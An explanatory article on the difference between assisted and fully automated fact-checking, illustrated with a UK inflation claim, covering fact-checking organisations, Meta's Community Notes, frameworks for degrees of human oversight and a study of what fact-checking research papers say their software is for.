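# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated fact-checking: purposes, methods and responsibility

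## What are the steps of a fact-check, and which can software take over?

Fact-checking means testing a statement, called the claim, against evidence and telling people the result, called the verdict. The verdict is usually a label such as true, false or misleading, with an explanation. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a professional may need several hours or days to check one claim, and people publish new claims far faster than that. Researchers and fact-checkers have therefore built software for parts of the work. In assisted fact-checking, a person still decides the verdict or whether to publish it. In fully automated fact-checking, software does everything from taking in the claim to publishing the verdict, and no person decides on the individual case.

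Fact-checking is older than the software and takes two forms, internal and external. In internal fact-checking, newspapers, magazines and book publishers check their own writers' work before it appears, partly to catch errors and partly to avoid legal trouble. External fact-checking deals with other people's public claims, and independent organisations such as Snopes in the United States or BOOM in India do most of it. Internal checkers can have a mistake fixed before anyone reads it, whereas external checkers start after the claim has spread, have no authority over the person who made it, and have to persuade strangers. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) treats the internal job as roughly a subset of the external one. Most of the software is for external checkers.

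### One claim, step by step

Suppose that in late May 2022 a British politician says on the radio that "inflation reached 9% last month".

First, someone has to notice the sentence. Fact-checkers read the papers and listen to broadcasts, and software lets them cover much more. The British charity Full Fact builds tools, for its own staff and other organisations, that transcribe live broadcasts and collect newspaper stories, online videos, social media posts and the record of Parliament. They gather about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, then marks the sentences that contain claims and the type of each claim. Full Fact uses one to remove predictions, which nobody can verify yet, and this step reduces hundreds of thousands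 of sentences to tens of thousands. Guo and colleagues give two other examples of uncheckable statements: "I woke up at 7 am today", for which nobody could collect evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful", which is an opinion. The inflation sentence passes easily because it contains a number that an official body publishes.

Tens of thousands of claims are still far too many for a small team to check, so the next step is to choose among them. Software gives each claim a check-worthiness score, an estimate of how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time, and Full Fact's staff see the highest-scoring claims under topic headings each morning. *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists public interest, possible harm and urgency as the considerations behind such scores. Urgency matters because practitioners report that a check has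 little effect on a false story after the first few hours. These judgements are not neutral, and software that learns from journalists' past choices can pick up their biases about whose claims need scrutiny. A person makes the final choice and might well pass over the inflation claim, because Full Fact looks for claims that may mislead and do harm, and an editor who had read that week's news would guess that this one was right.

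If the editor carries on, the next step is to look for an earlier check of the same claim, because politicians repeat themselves. Researchers call this claim matching. Full Fact's tool for it began by turning each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The more nearly parallel two vectors are, the closer the sentences should be in meaning. This method confused different people and places, so the engineers added components that recognise names and parts of speech, then trained another model to predict a match. More recently they added a generative language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It needs far fewer examples of matching claims, which makes it easier to adapt to new languages. A person still has to review the results, because an old check could match the new claim word for word but concern a different figure. For example, a politician who said the same words in April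 2022 was talking about March.

Evidence retrieval, the fourth step, is mostly search. A program turns the claim into queries, ranks the documents it finds and picks out the relevant passages. Ordinary search engines rank by relevance, as Warren and colleagues note, and a relevant page can be wrong. Many research systems therefore assume that one source, such as Wikipedia, is trustworthy and test only whether the claim agrees with it. Human checkers trace a number back to whoever produced it and call an expert if necessary. For this claim, the source is the Office for National Statistics, which publishes British price figures. Its release for April 2022 contains several figures that could be called "inflation", and Financial Planning Today reported one more, the older Retail Prices Index.

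| Measure, change over 12 months | March 2022 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Prices Index (CPI) | 7% | 9% |
| CPI including owner occupiers' housing costs (CPIH) | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Retail Prices Index (RPI) | 9% | 11.1% |

Each figure compares a month with the same month a year earlier. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Cost of living statistics* describes this as the most common way to measure inflation. Over April alone, the CPI rose by 2.5%.

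For the verdict, software predicts a label from the claim and the retrieved passages. Some systems choose between two labels, others add "not enough information", and others copy the graded scales of fact-checking websites. Guo and colleagues often prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because in many cases the software never assesses whether the evidence is sound. The official table shows that the late-May claim is right on the CPI, the measure in the government's inflation target, but someone still has to decide which index the politician meant and what listeners would take from the words. The same sentence in April would have been right on the RPI and two percentage points too high on the CPI. Although the late-May claim is true on the CPI, a listener who took it to mean that prices rose 9% during April alone would be badly misinformed.

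Full Fact wrote in February 2025 that no generative model could reliably answer the question "Is this claim true?", so it never asked one. Models have improved a good deal since then. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), the plan for an annual research competition in fact-checking software, still described claims with numbers as harder for language models to verify than other claims. That is weak evidence about the best current systems, because the worked examples that the organisers gave to competitors came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

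The next step is the justification, which shows readers how the evidence leads to the verdict. Just calling a claim false often persuades no one. Software can highlight or summarise the passages that mattered most, and a language model can draft the whole article. The CheckThat! competition added this last task in 2026, giving each system the claim, the verdict and the evidence and requiring a full article with citations. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes one entry, which builds its article around the verdict it receives. In earlier tests, Struß and colleagues had found that machine-written articles were much worse than those of experts, mainly because they did not build a coherent argument from the evidence. At Full Fact, people write the articles, and colleagues review and edit them. For the inflation claim, a few sentences would be enough, as long as one explained that 9%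 was the rise over a year.

The next step is the publication decision, which determines whether readers will see the verdict. An editor makes this decision in a professional organisation, but nobody makes it for the particular claim in a fully automated system. An editor who can stop the article is a human in the loop, a person who must approve the output before it takes effect. Software helps with distribution. For example, Full Fact adds ClaimReview, a standard set of machine-readable tags, to its articles so that search engines can find the fact-checks and show them elsewhere.

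After publication, fact-checkers also ask people to correct the record. In one case, Full Fact's software flagged a misreported study on prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which printed its own correction. Claim matching can also help at this stage by alerting staff when a member of parliament repeats a claim the staff have already debunked. Fact-checkers make mistakes too. Software can flag a newer figure that conflicts with an old article, but a person has to hear the complaint, recheck the evidence and change the verdict if it was wrong.

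### Where looking up the figure is not enough

Some real claims are nearly as simple as the invented one. In 2024, Full Fact's tools detected a claim that inflation had been over 10% the previous autumn, which the official monthly figures showed was false. Full Fact's *Inflation was not over 10% last autumn* reports that the CPI rate was 6.7% in September 2023 and no higher than 4.6% in the next three months. It had last been above 10% in March 2023.

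Claims are harder to check when the verdict depends on context, such as the starting date of a comparison. In March 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told the House of Commons that inflation had fallen, while her Conservative opponent Mel Stride said that it was up. Both claims had some support. Full Fact's *Is inflation up or down under Labour?* gives the latest rate as 3%, which was above the 2.2% of July 2024, when Labour took office, but below the 3.8% of the previous summer. A program that retrieved all three figures correctly would still need to choose a starting date, as each speaker had. The same problem arises in an American example from Guo and colleagues' survey, Donald Trump's 2020 statement that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Obama and Biden "brought back nothing". PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, credited the Obama years with 916,000 jobs,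 but only by starting the count at the recovery from the recession, which it judged the fairest comparison. It rated the statement false, based on that judgement about fairness as well as on the data.

In other cases, checkers have to ask for information that has not been published. The Office for National Statistics admitted in 2025 that its inflation figure for the year to April, 3.5%, was too high because of incorrect data, but it left the figure unrevised on its website. Some news outlets then reported the next month's figure as a drop. For *Did inflation drop last month?*, Full Fact's staff asked the office why the figure still stood, and learned that it revises CPI figures only in exceptional circumstances. Until Full Fact published that answer, a search of official sources would have turned up a figure that the office knew was wrong. Checkers may also have to identify the evidence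 behind a claim about science. If a post says that a Stanford study shows vaccines don't work but gives no link, the checker has to work out which study it refers to, then judge whether the study is any good and whether the post reports it fairly.

### The organisations and the platforms

Fact-checking is a small profession. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries in June 2026, more than twice as many as ten years before but fewer than the peak of 464 in 2024. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) traces the profession's main body, the International Fact-Checking Network, to a series of meetings that began in London in 2014, when the lab's director brought together about 50 people. The network is now part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation in the United States. Its members sign a Code of Principles that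 requires them to disclose their methods, funding and corrections policy, and to document each check well enough for someone else to repeat it.

Much of the money for fact-checking has come from the platforms where the false claims circulate. Through its fact-checking programme, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, passed suspect posts to independent organisations and paid them for their work. The fact-checkers chose which claims to examine, did their own reporting and rated the posts. Meta then reduced the spread of posts rated false or misleading, according to PolitiFact, which took part. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of the programme in the United States, but it continued elsewhere and remained a large source of income for fact-checkers. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that Meta's payments made up an average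 of 34.3% of revenue among 137 organisations in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before.

Meta replaced the professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system from the social network X. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. By September 2026 Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States and more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, puts the share of notes published on X at around 10%. If X is a guide, most notes that Meta's volunteers write never appear.

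It is disputed whether volunteers replace professional fact-checkers or do a different job. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X the rate was 20.5%. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the old programme, and that its notes are newer than X's. Both findings can be true, since volunteers may write more corrections but about other claims. The analysis covers only one bureau's choice of posts, and it doesn't measure whether the notes are accurate. But the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. After the US midterms of November 2026, the first nationwide vote under the new system, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians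 — but weren't always fact checks*, found that volunteers had corrected politicians, though not always with what a professional would call a fact-check.

Meta has begun testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards dropping its paid fact-checking programme there too. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged it to keep both, partly because the notes often rely on professional fact-checks. The source is an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), and AFP takes part in Meta's programme.

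Three deployment models, or arrangements of people and software for checking claims and using the results, are now in use. In the first, a professional uses tools like Full Fact's to find and research the inflation claim, and an editor signs off the article. In the second, a reader asks a chatbot about the same claim and gets a verdict within seconds, without an editor reviewing it. In the third, an automated account writes a Community Note under the politician's post, and volunteers' ratings determine whether ordinary readers see it.

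## What counts as having a human in the loop?

All three deployment models involve people, but whether any of these people counts as a human in the loop depends on the test. Some researchers ask who gives the verdict, and others ask who decides to publish it. Still others ask whether the software takes over a whole job or only a task within it, or how much a user can control it. These tests often give the same result, which is probably why people treat them as one, but they give different results for enough real systems to cause problems.

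### Verdicts, jobs and steering

Early writing on the subject sorted software by its purpose and paid less attention to who was in charge. A 2018 factsheet by the journalism scholar Lucas Graves for the Reuters Institute at Oxford divided automated fact-checking into three aims: identifying doubtful claims, verifying them, and getting corrections to the audience quickly. Verification included both software that reached a verdict and software that helped a journalist reach one, so a program that gives a reporter a table of price figures was in the same category as one that puts the word "false" on a television screen.

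In *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) asked what help professional fact-checkers wanted at each step of their work. They cited Full Fact's interviews with 24 organisations, in which most fact-checkers did not expect to use tools that automate the verdict in the foreseeable future. They also argued for leaving the verdict to a person, because fact-checking organisations depend on their readers' trust and publishing wrong verdicts could badly damage it. They considered a machine's verdict more useful inside the newsroom, where someone can read the evidence and reasoning before writing the article. The technology they surveyed has dated more than this argument, which assumes only that software sometimes gets verdicts wrong.

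In a newsroom, the same few people usually decide both the verdict and whether to publish it. Software allows a person and a program to split these decisions. An editor can publish a verdict that a language model wrote, and a program can attach a journalist's verdict to a post the journalist has never seen. Assisted fact-checking requires a person to make only one of the two decisions, so the term covers very different jobs.

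Many computer scientists use "human in the loop" even more broadly. Das and colleagues apply it to crowd workers who do small parts of a task, to people who label examples for a program or correct it as it learns, and to people who make the final decision with a program's advice. In one of their examples, people labelled the posts that a rumour-detection program classified with the least confidence. The program needed far fewer labels to do as well as conventionally trained ones. After training, such a program can run with no human oversight, so the labellers influence every later result without approving any of them.

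A person can be in the loop at one step of fact-checking and absent from the next. Das and colleagues describe a Duke University project in which an expert read the claims that a program called ClaimBuster had flagged, picked out the important ones and emailed them to fact-checking organisations. PolitiFact published articles on some of those claims. The expert decided which claims to pass on, but someone else decided the verdict. *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2024) is therefore too sweeping when it describes existing human-in-the-loop work in fact-checking as using people only to train and validate models.

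*Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes replacing a job from replacing a task in its instructions for a program that sorts research papers by their intended use. Under these rules, a paper proposes automated fact-checking only if it covers every step and explicitly states that software should do the whole process. It proposes assisted fact-checking if it improves one or more steps for journalists, or if a person stays in the loop. The rules label a paper "vague debunking" if it does not make clear whether its software would help fact-checkers or replace them.

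These rules combine two tests that can conflict. Suppose a system detects the inflation claim in a radio broadcast, finds the official figures and writes an article for an editor to approve before publication. The system covers every step up to publication, which suggests automated fact-checking, but a person must approve the result, which suggests assisted fact-checking. The sorting program also applied the categories unreliably. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed papers and wrongly labelled ones, it scored about 51 for automated fact-checking, 57 for assisted and 32 for vague debunking. Some of the errors must come from the program, which relied on a small Gemini model from 2024, but others are probably due to introductions that don't specify who is supposed to do what.

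The newest of these classifications adds steering. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, compare 18 systems for checking claims against tables of data, or for closely related work. They score four things:

- **Detection:** whether software finds the claims, the user selects them, or both.
- **Verification:** whether the system tests a claim automatically, and whether the user can question it in conversation, inspect the table or draw a chart.
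- **Determination:** whether the user can record a verdict.
- **Human agency:** how far the user can overrule the software and move between several tools.

The researchers classify seven of the systems as fully automated and eleven as human-in-the-loop, but six of the eleven give the user no way to record a verdict. One of those six, T-REX, shows the model's reasoning and highlights the relevant cells of a table, but doesn't let the user overrule the software. StatCheck, another of the six, finds statistics for journalists, who then make their judgement outside the system. The text gives Aletheia as an example of full automation, while the table lists it as human-in-the-loop, because it automates the whole process but lets users correct its filters and give their own verdicts. FYI, the researchers' own browser extension, is the only system with full marks in every column, but this is less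 impressive because the researchers also chose the columns.

FYI shows that people using the same interface can fill the role of human in the loop very differently. Its software can suggest claims and verdicts, but only the user can submit a verdict, and a claim the user has highlighted takes priority over an overlapping one from the software. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues watched 22 people use it on an article about films. One participant never used the AI to verify anything. Two others examined only claims the AI had picked out, and marked every one as verified. The participants were mostly comfortable with data and used AI daily, so the study can't show how common each habit is among ordinary readers.

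*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) varied how much users steered a fact-checking assistant in an experiment with 961 people. In one version, users chose a line of inquiry, such as the source's record or the strongest arguments on each side, and gave a provisional judgement after each batch of evidence. The software withheld its own verdict. Another version gave users a finished verdict with the evidence. Both versions immediately made people more accurate. Ten days later, when people judged new claims without the software, neither group did better than people who had read unrelated news, so leaving the verdict to users was apparently not enough to teach them to check claims. People who had searched for themselves did do better than the news readers, but they joined in a later phase, so comparisons with them are weaker than those among the other groups.

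### Degrees of automation

Engineers designing cockpits and control rooms faced this problem long before fact-checkers did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes a system by four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single label for the whole system doesn't show how much of each function is left to people.

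The scale they used for decisions has ten levels and goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 it acts without waiting. It always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

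In fact-checking, acquiring information means monitoring broadcasts and finding evidence, and analysing it means comparing the claim with that evidence. Deciding means choosing a verdict and whether to publish it, and acting means publishing it. Suppose a company sells three products and advertises each as "AI with a human in the loop".

| Invented product | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Publishing |
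|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research desk | Software finds the claim and the official figures | A journalist compares them | The journalist decides without a suggestion (level 1) | The journalist posts the article |
| Approval desk | Software finds the claim and the official figures | Software compares them and drafts a verdict | An editor must approve the draft (level 5) | Software posts it |
| Veto desk | Software finds the claim and the official figures | Software compares them and drafts a verdict | The draft goes ahead unless an editor objects within ten minutes (level 6) | Software posts it |

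The late-May inflation claim shows how the three desks differ. A journalist at the research desk sees that the official indices differ and has to work out which one the politician meant. The editor at the approval desk reads a draft with the verdict "true". If the draft leaves out the other indices or the fact that the rise took place over a year, the editor may not think to ask about them. At the veto desk, the same draft is published if the editor is away and doesn't block it.

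The research desk and the approval desk both do assisted fact-checking. The veto desk is fully automated whenever the ten minutes pass without anyone looking, because nobody has then decided on the claim. But the person's work arguably changes more between the research desk and the approval desk, because the editor at the approval desk no longer does the comparison. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Someone who approves drafts all day does a different job from someone who investigates claims, and may be worse placed to notice what a draft leaves out.

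There is good reason to automate some functions more than others. Das and colleagues point out that filtering out opinions and other uncheckable sentences is tedious and low-risk, so fact-checkers may accept software for it without much concern about how it works. A verdict carries far more risk, and they are likely to want to know how the program reached it. The four functions need some adapting, though, because the verdict and the publication decision share one column. A newsroom where one person writes the verdict and another can refuse to publish it would need a separate column for each.

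### Approving, supervising and setting rules

Most discussions don't need all ten levels. For the publication decision, three degrees of human involvement cover most cases, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person is away.

The kinds of human involvement differ in what happens when the person goes home. If an editor must approve each verdict, no more verdicts are published. This editor is a human in the loop in the strict sense. If the editor only supervises, with the power to veto, verdicts keep appearing. Engineers often describe this supervisor as "on the loop". If the person only set rules beforehand, their absence makes no difference, because they finished their work before the claim was made.

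Setting rules is still a human judgement, and it can decide a great many cases without anyone considering what each speaker meant. Suppose an editor tells the software to publish "true" whenever a politician's inflation figure matches the latest Consumer Prices Index rate, and "false" otherwise. The software would rate the late-May claim true and the same words in April false, although the April claim was right on the Retail Prices Index. If the editor had allowed a match with either index, the software would have rated both claims true.

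Inconsistent terms make these differences harder to see. Hrckova and colleagues call a system "automatic" if it works without human intervention and "automated" if it needs human input or monitoring but the technology is in control. Chamoun and colleagues don't call fact-checking automated if a human is in the loop. Hrckova and colleagues would rather aim for "autonomation", a term from Toyota's factories for machines that don't need constant watching but whose mistakes workers can quickly correct. That is a sensible aim for newsroom tools, but it leaves open whether mistakes are corrected before or after readers see them, which matters a great deal in fact-checking.

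None of the three degrees measures attention. If the approval desk produces 600 drafts in an eight-hour shift, a single editor has 48 seconds for each. The editor can still stop any draft, and the system counts as assisted even if the editor approves every draft unread.

### Three hard cases

A reader who asks a chatbot about the inflation claim is a human and is closely involved. The reader chose the claim, can ask for sources and can reject the answer. Chamoun and colleagues have a category for tools of this kind, "assisted media consumption", which covers both websites where people can test a claim and warnings added to social media posts. On that view, the software assists the reader.

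A reader's ability to reject a verdict isn't enough to put a human in the loop. Readers can always reject what they read, so every published verdict would then have a human in the loop, including the veto desk's, and the distinction would disappear. The chatbot's fact-checking is fully automated because its verdict reaches its audience, even if that is one person, without anyone approving it first. This changes if the reader posts the answer under the politician's video, because a person has then decided to publish it to a new audience. It also changes if the person asking is a journalist who treats the answer as a lead and writes the verdict after checking it. The same program giving the same answer can therefore be part of an assisted or a fully automated arrangement, so the label depends on how the software is deployed. A version that withholds its verdict from the reader, like the one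 Churina and colleagues tested, is not fully automated.

A crowd that approves a machine's text has a role closer to that of an editor who approves it. When an AI note writer proposes a Community Note, the note can't be published without volunteers' ratings, but no single volunteer's rating is necessary. The platform uses a formula it has chosen to combine the ratings and determine whether the note is published. The volunteers are in the loop as a group, but none of them can explain the outcome as an editor could explain an approval.

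The most awkward case is a human verdict that software copies to similar posts or statements. Squash, a system from the Duke Reporters' Lab that Nakov and colleagues describe, transcribed live speeches and looked for claims that matched existing fact-checks. A person had decided the verdict, but only the software had determined that the new statement made the same claim. Such a match can be wrong even when the words are identical, as with inflation claims made a month apart. Correct matches bring a journalist's work to the audience quickly, but a wrong match attaches a verdict to a statement that nobody has checked.

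Software can apply a person's verdict on one claim to a new statement. Whether this counts as assisted fact-checking depends on which of the two is treated as the case, because a person decided the verdict for the original claim but not for the new statement. Describing the arrangement in full, as a human verdict that software applies, is clearer than calling it either assisted or fully automated.

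The two-way distinction is still worth keeping because it shows whether a verdict could have reached readers without anyone approving it, and so whether someone can be asked why they approved it if it is wrong. It doesn't show who chose the claim, what evidence the approver saw or how long they had. These things could easily affect accuracy, so an experiment in which people research a claim and write their own verdicts is weak evidence about an editor who gets a finished draft every 48 seconds, although both are assisted fact-checking.

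## What do researchers say each kind of system is for, and who is meant to use it?

Whether a program assists a fact-checker or replaces one depends on how people deploy it, and researchers usually publish their papers before anyone does. The papers normally open with a few paragraphs about why the work matters. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined those paragraphs in 100 influential papers to learn what the software was for and who should use it. They found the description of its use too vague to assess in 56 of the papers.

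### How the study worked

Guo and colleagues maintain an online list of papers on fact-checking and related tasks, such as spotting rumours, to accompany their survey. Schlichtkrull and colleagues took the 100 most cited papers on that list, which date from 2008 to 2021, with 77 from 2018 or later. They copied the sentences in each introduction that explained what the paper did or why, and turned to the abstract if something important was missing. They recorded only what those sentences stated explicitly. For example, if a program would obviously suit a newsroom but the introduction never mentioned journalists, they did not count journalists as its users.

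Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum labelled the papers themselves. After a pilot on five papers, they went through all 100, adding a new label whenever no existing one fitted. They then merged their labels into one list, drew a flowchart for deciding each paper's overall purpose, and labelled all 100 papers again without adding new labels. This second round gave the papers they had read early the same choice of labels as those they had read late.

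To measure how far they agreed on the purposes, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because a paper could have several purposes, the researchers used the Jaccard distance to account for partial agreement. This is the share of the labels chosen by either person that were not chosen by both. If one person gave a paper two labels and the other gave it only one of those two, the distance is one half. Their alpha was 0.76, which means they disagreed about a quarter as much as they would have by chance. That is respectable for judgements of this kind, but the same two people had written the definitions, and an outsider might apply them differently.

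### One claim, two systems

The study breaks each intended use into six elements. Data subjects are the people whose statements or behaviour the software analyses, and data actors are the people who should act on its output. The model owner is the organisation that has the system and decides how to deploy it. Modelling means are the technique, application means are what somebody does with the output, and ends are the purpose. The table applies these elements to two invented systems that both handle a politician's claim that "inflation reached 9% last month".

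| Element | Assisted system | Fully automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Data subjects | Politicians | Politicians |
| Data actors | Journalists at a fact-checking organisation | Readers of the finished articles |
| Model owner | The fact-checking organisation | The company that runs the website |
| Modelling means | Classification: a program scores each sentence | Evidence retrieval, classification and text generation |
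| Application means | Ranking claims, so that journalists start with the most important | Replacing the fact-checkers |
| Ends | Limiting misinformation | Limiting misinformation |

Both kinds of system have the same subjects and ends, so an introduction that mentions only these doesn't show which kind the researchers want. Naming the technique doesn't show it either, because the same classifier could rank sentences for a journalist, attach a warning to a post or delete the post, which are three different application means. The two kinds of system differ mainly in who acts on the output and what they do with it.

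Those were the details that researchers tended to leave out. Among the accounts that Schlichtkrull and colleagues considered clear, 51% named a data actor. Among the vague ones the figure was never above about 7%. Owners were rarer still, appearing in about 10% of clear accounts and 3% of vague ones, although it is the owner who decides whether a classifier ranks posts or deletes them. (These percentages count accounts of intended use, and a single paper can contain several. The percentages in the next table count papers.)

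### The uses researchers had in mind

| Intended use | Share of papers | What the researchers proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated external fact-checking | 22% | Software does the whole job of checking other people's public claims |
| Assisted external fact-checking | 18% | Software helps professional or amateur journalists do that job |
| Assisted media consumption | 8% | Software gives readers warnings or evidence, or lets them test a claim |
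| Scientific curiosity | 8% | Nobody uses the software; building it teaches researchers about language or misinformation |
| Assisted knowledge curation | 7% | Software helps people keep errors out of a reference work such as Wikipedia |
| Assisted internal fact-checking | 4% | Software helps journalists check their own articles before publication |
| Automated content moderation | 4% | Software acts on social media posts with no human moderator |
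| Law enforcement | 1% | Police or courts use the software as a lie detector |
| Vague identification | 31% | Software detects false claims, and nobody explains what happens next |
| Vague opposition | 19% | Software will somehow help against misinformation |
| Vague debunking | 14% | Software produces evidence or verdicts, for or instead of fact-checkers |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can have several purposes. Full automation was the most common clear purpose, at a time when the software was far weaker than it is now. Fully automated fact-checking publishes an argument about the claim, while automated moderation removes the post or moves it down the page. None of the 100 papers fell into the researchers' category for software that helps human moderators decide which posts to remove.

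In vague identification, researchers say they want to find false claims but not what should happen next. Once a program has flagged a claim about inflation, a platform could remove or label the post, or a journalist could investigate, and each choice carries its own risks. In vague opposition, researchers don't even say that the goal is to find false claims. A typical introduction describes the harm that misinformation does and then presents a new dataset or classifier without explaining how it would help. One of the study's examples is FEVER, a widely used collection of about 185,000 claims that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Vlachos, who co-wrote the study, also helped create FEVER.

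Vague debunking matters most to the distinction between assisted and fully automated fact-checking, because the researchers clearly want to produce evidence-backed refutations, as fact-checkers do, but don't say whether a fact-checker will still be involved. The usual argument for the software, that journalists cannot debunk every false claim on social media, supports both approaches. Schlichtkrull and colleagues wrote model introductions to guide their labelling, and the ones for assisted checking and full automation are word for word the same until the last sentence. There, one suggests that journalists could use software to sort claims or find evidence, and the other concludes that "the process must be automated". If a researcher leaves out that last sentence, a reader cannot tell whether the software is meant to help fact-checkers or replace them.

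### Techniques that do not fit the job

A paper can have a clear purpose and still propose a technique that doesn't suit it. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included evidence retrieval, so at least half must have proposed to classify claims without retrieving evidence. Yet a good fact-check consists mostly of finding and explaining evidence, and the label is the smallest part. A program given only the words "inflation reached 9% last month" has to return the same verdict in April 2022 as in late May, though the official rate changed in between. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because these figures don't count retrieval that was described only in the body of a paper.

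Xiao and Mayer (2023) reached a similar view in *SoK*, a review later updated to cover 248 well-cited papers from 2009 to 2024. They found that very few methods for detecting misinformation verified any facts. Most relied on indirect signs such as writing style, the reputation of the source or the way a post spread. They also retested one of these programs, a classifier that had scored 99.5% on its original collection of real and fake news, using articles from Reuters and The New York Times. They falsified half of the articles by changing names, numbers and verbs while keeping the style. The program's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. It had evidently learned to recognize the style of certain news articles, which makes it of little use as a replacement for a fact-checker.

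Assisted systems had mismatches too. Several papers proposed giving fact-checkers a veracity score, a number for how likely a claim is to be true, but fact-checkers have told researchers that they doubt its usefulness. A journalist who learns that a claim is "83% likely to be false" still has to find the evidence and write the article. Fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, interviewed for *From Trust to Truth* (2025), similarly complained that ambiguous output is not enough for people who need concrete evidence. A score might still help with a different task, deciding which claim to look at first. Within the 2023 sample, proposals to give people only labels or scores became less common over the years.

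Researchers increasingly build software that justifies its verdicts, and these justifications have to suit whoever reads them. A journalist may want links to the original documents, while a casual reader may want only two sentences. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that only about 6% of the accounts that involved producing justifications mentioned who would act on them.

In moderation, the proposed application didn't fit the purpose. Half of the accounts of automated content moderation proposed having software remove whatever it classified as false. The 2023 study cites research in which removing a message made it spread more on other platforms, or made people seek it out because someone had tried to hide it. A biased classifier could also delete true statements, and its owner could misuse it to suppress unwelcome ones. These are good reasons not to assume that removal works, but they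 don't establish that it does more harm than good overall. This finding also rests on very few papers, since only four of the 100 proposed automated moderation.

Only 18% of the clear accounts cited earlier research on whether the proposed use would be effective, and some of those citations didn't support the claim. For example, researchers cited a 2011 paper on computational journalism as evidence that full automation is effective, but the paper had only suggested that the task might be relevant. Others argued that software must do the work because false claims are dangerous and fact-checkers are slow, which is a reason to want a solution but not evidence that the proposed one works.

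### When good evidence misleads

Schlichtkrull and colleagues call it naive to think that showing the evidence behind a label fully solves the problem of giving only the label. They describe three ways in which even credible evidence can leave people worse informed.

A system can persuade people just by choosing which evidence to show them. If it ranks one document as the most relevant, users may accept that ranking even if they would have chosen differently themselves. For example, if it answers the inflation question with the Retail Prices Index at the top, a hurried journalist may never ask whether the politician meant the Consumer Prices Index. Researchers who study newsrooms had already seen a similar problem with ordinary search engines, where reporters close to a deadline relied too heavily on the top results.

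People tend to believe claims they see often, and a program may retrieve many documents that all go back to one source. Ten newspaper articles with the mistaken official inflation figure for April 2025 would look like ten independent confirmations, though all of them took the figure from the same source.

Prejudice can also distort what people infer from accurate evidence. The study uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's example of the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jurors learn that a black man ran away and, because of their racism, treat this as proof of guilt. A biased retrieval system could do similar damage by drawing attention to true but irrelevant facts that fit a stereotype. Retrieving more documents on the topic would not prevent this.

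Most of the support for this argument comes from psychology, philosophy and research on search engines, and the study did not test any of the three effects on people using fact-checking software. The study also cites contrary evidence from Fan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that crowd workers judged claims more accurately when they had short evidence briefs from an automated system. The two positions are compatible, because evidence can help on average and still mislead when the sources share an error or the reader has a prejudice. An average score would not show those cases.

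Two of the three researchers have since worked on a partial remedy. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) observe that many systems still treat a source as reliable because a search engine ranked it highly. They want to add a background check on each news outlet, a short text about its owners, its politics and its record of failed fact-checks. Language models do not yet seem good at writing these, though the test used mostly small or older models. The best model, given documents on 200 outlets, reproduced about 30% of the facts in background checks that volunteers had written. A background check also would not have caught the inflation error, because the error came from a source that any such check would rate highly.

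### Why so vague, and what to do about it

Schlichtkrull and colleagues offered only guesses about why researchers are vague about what their systems are for and who should use them, and noted that a proper answer would require interviewing those researchers. One possible cause is that many popular datasets contain artificial claims or no evidence, which makes it awkward to promise anything about real misinformation. Another is that beating the best score on a shared test is easier than running a study with journalists. People who have worked on detection for years may also think its value is self-evident, and computer scientists may find the research on persuasion and journalism hard to get into.

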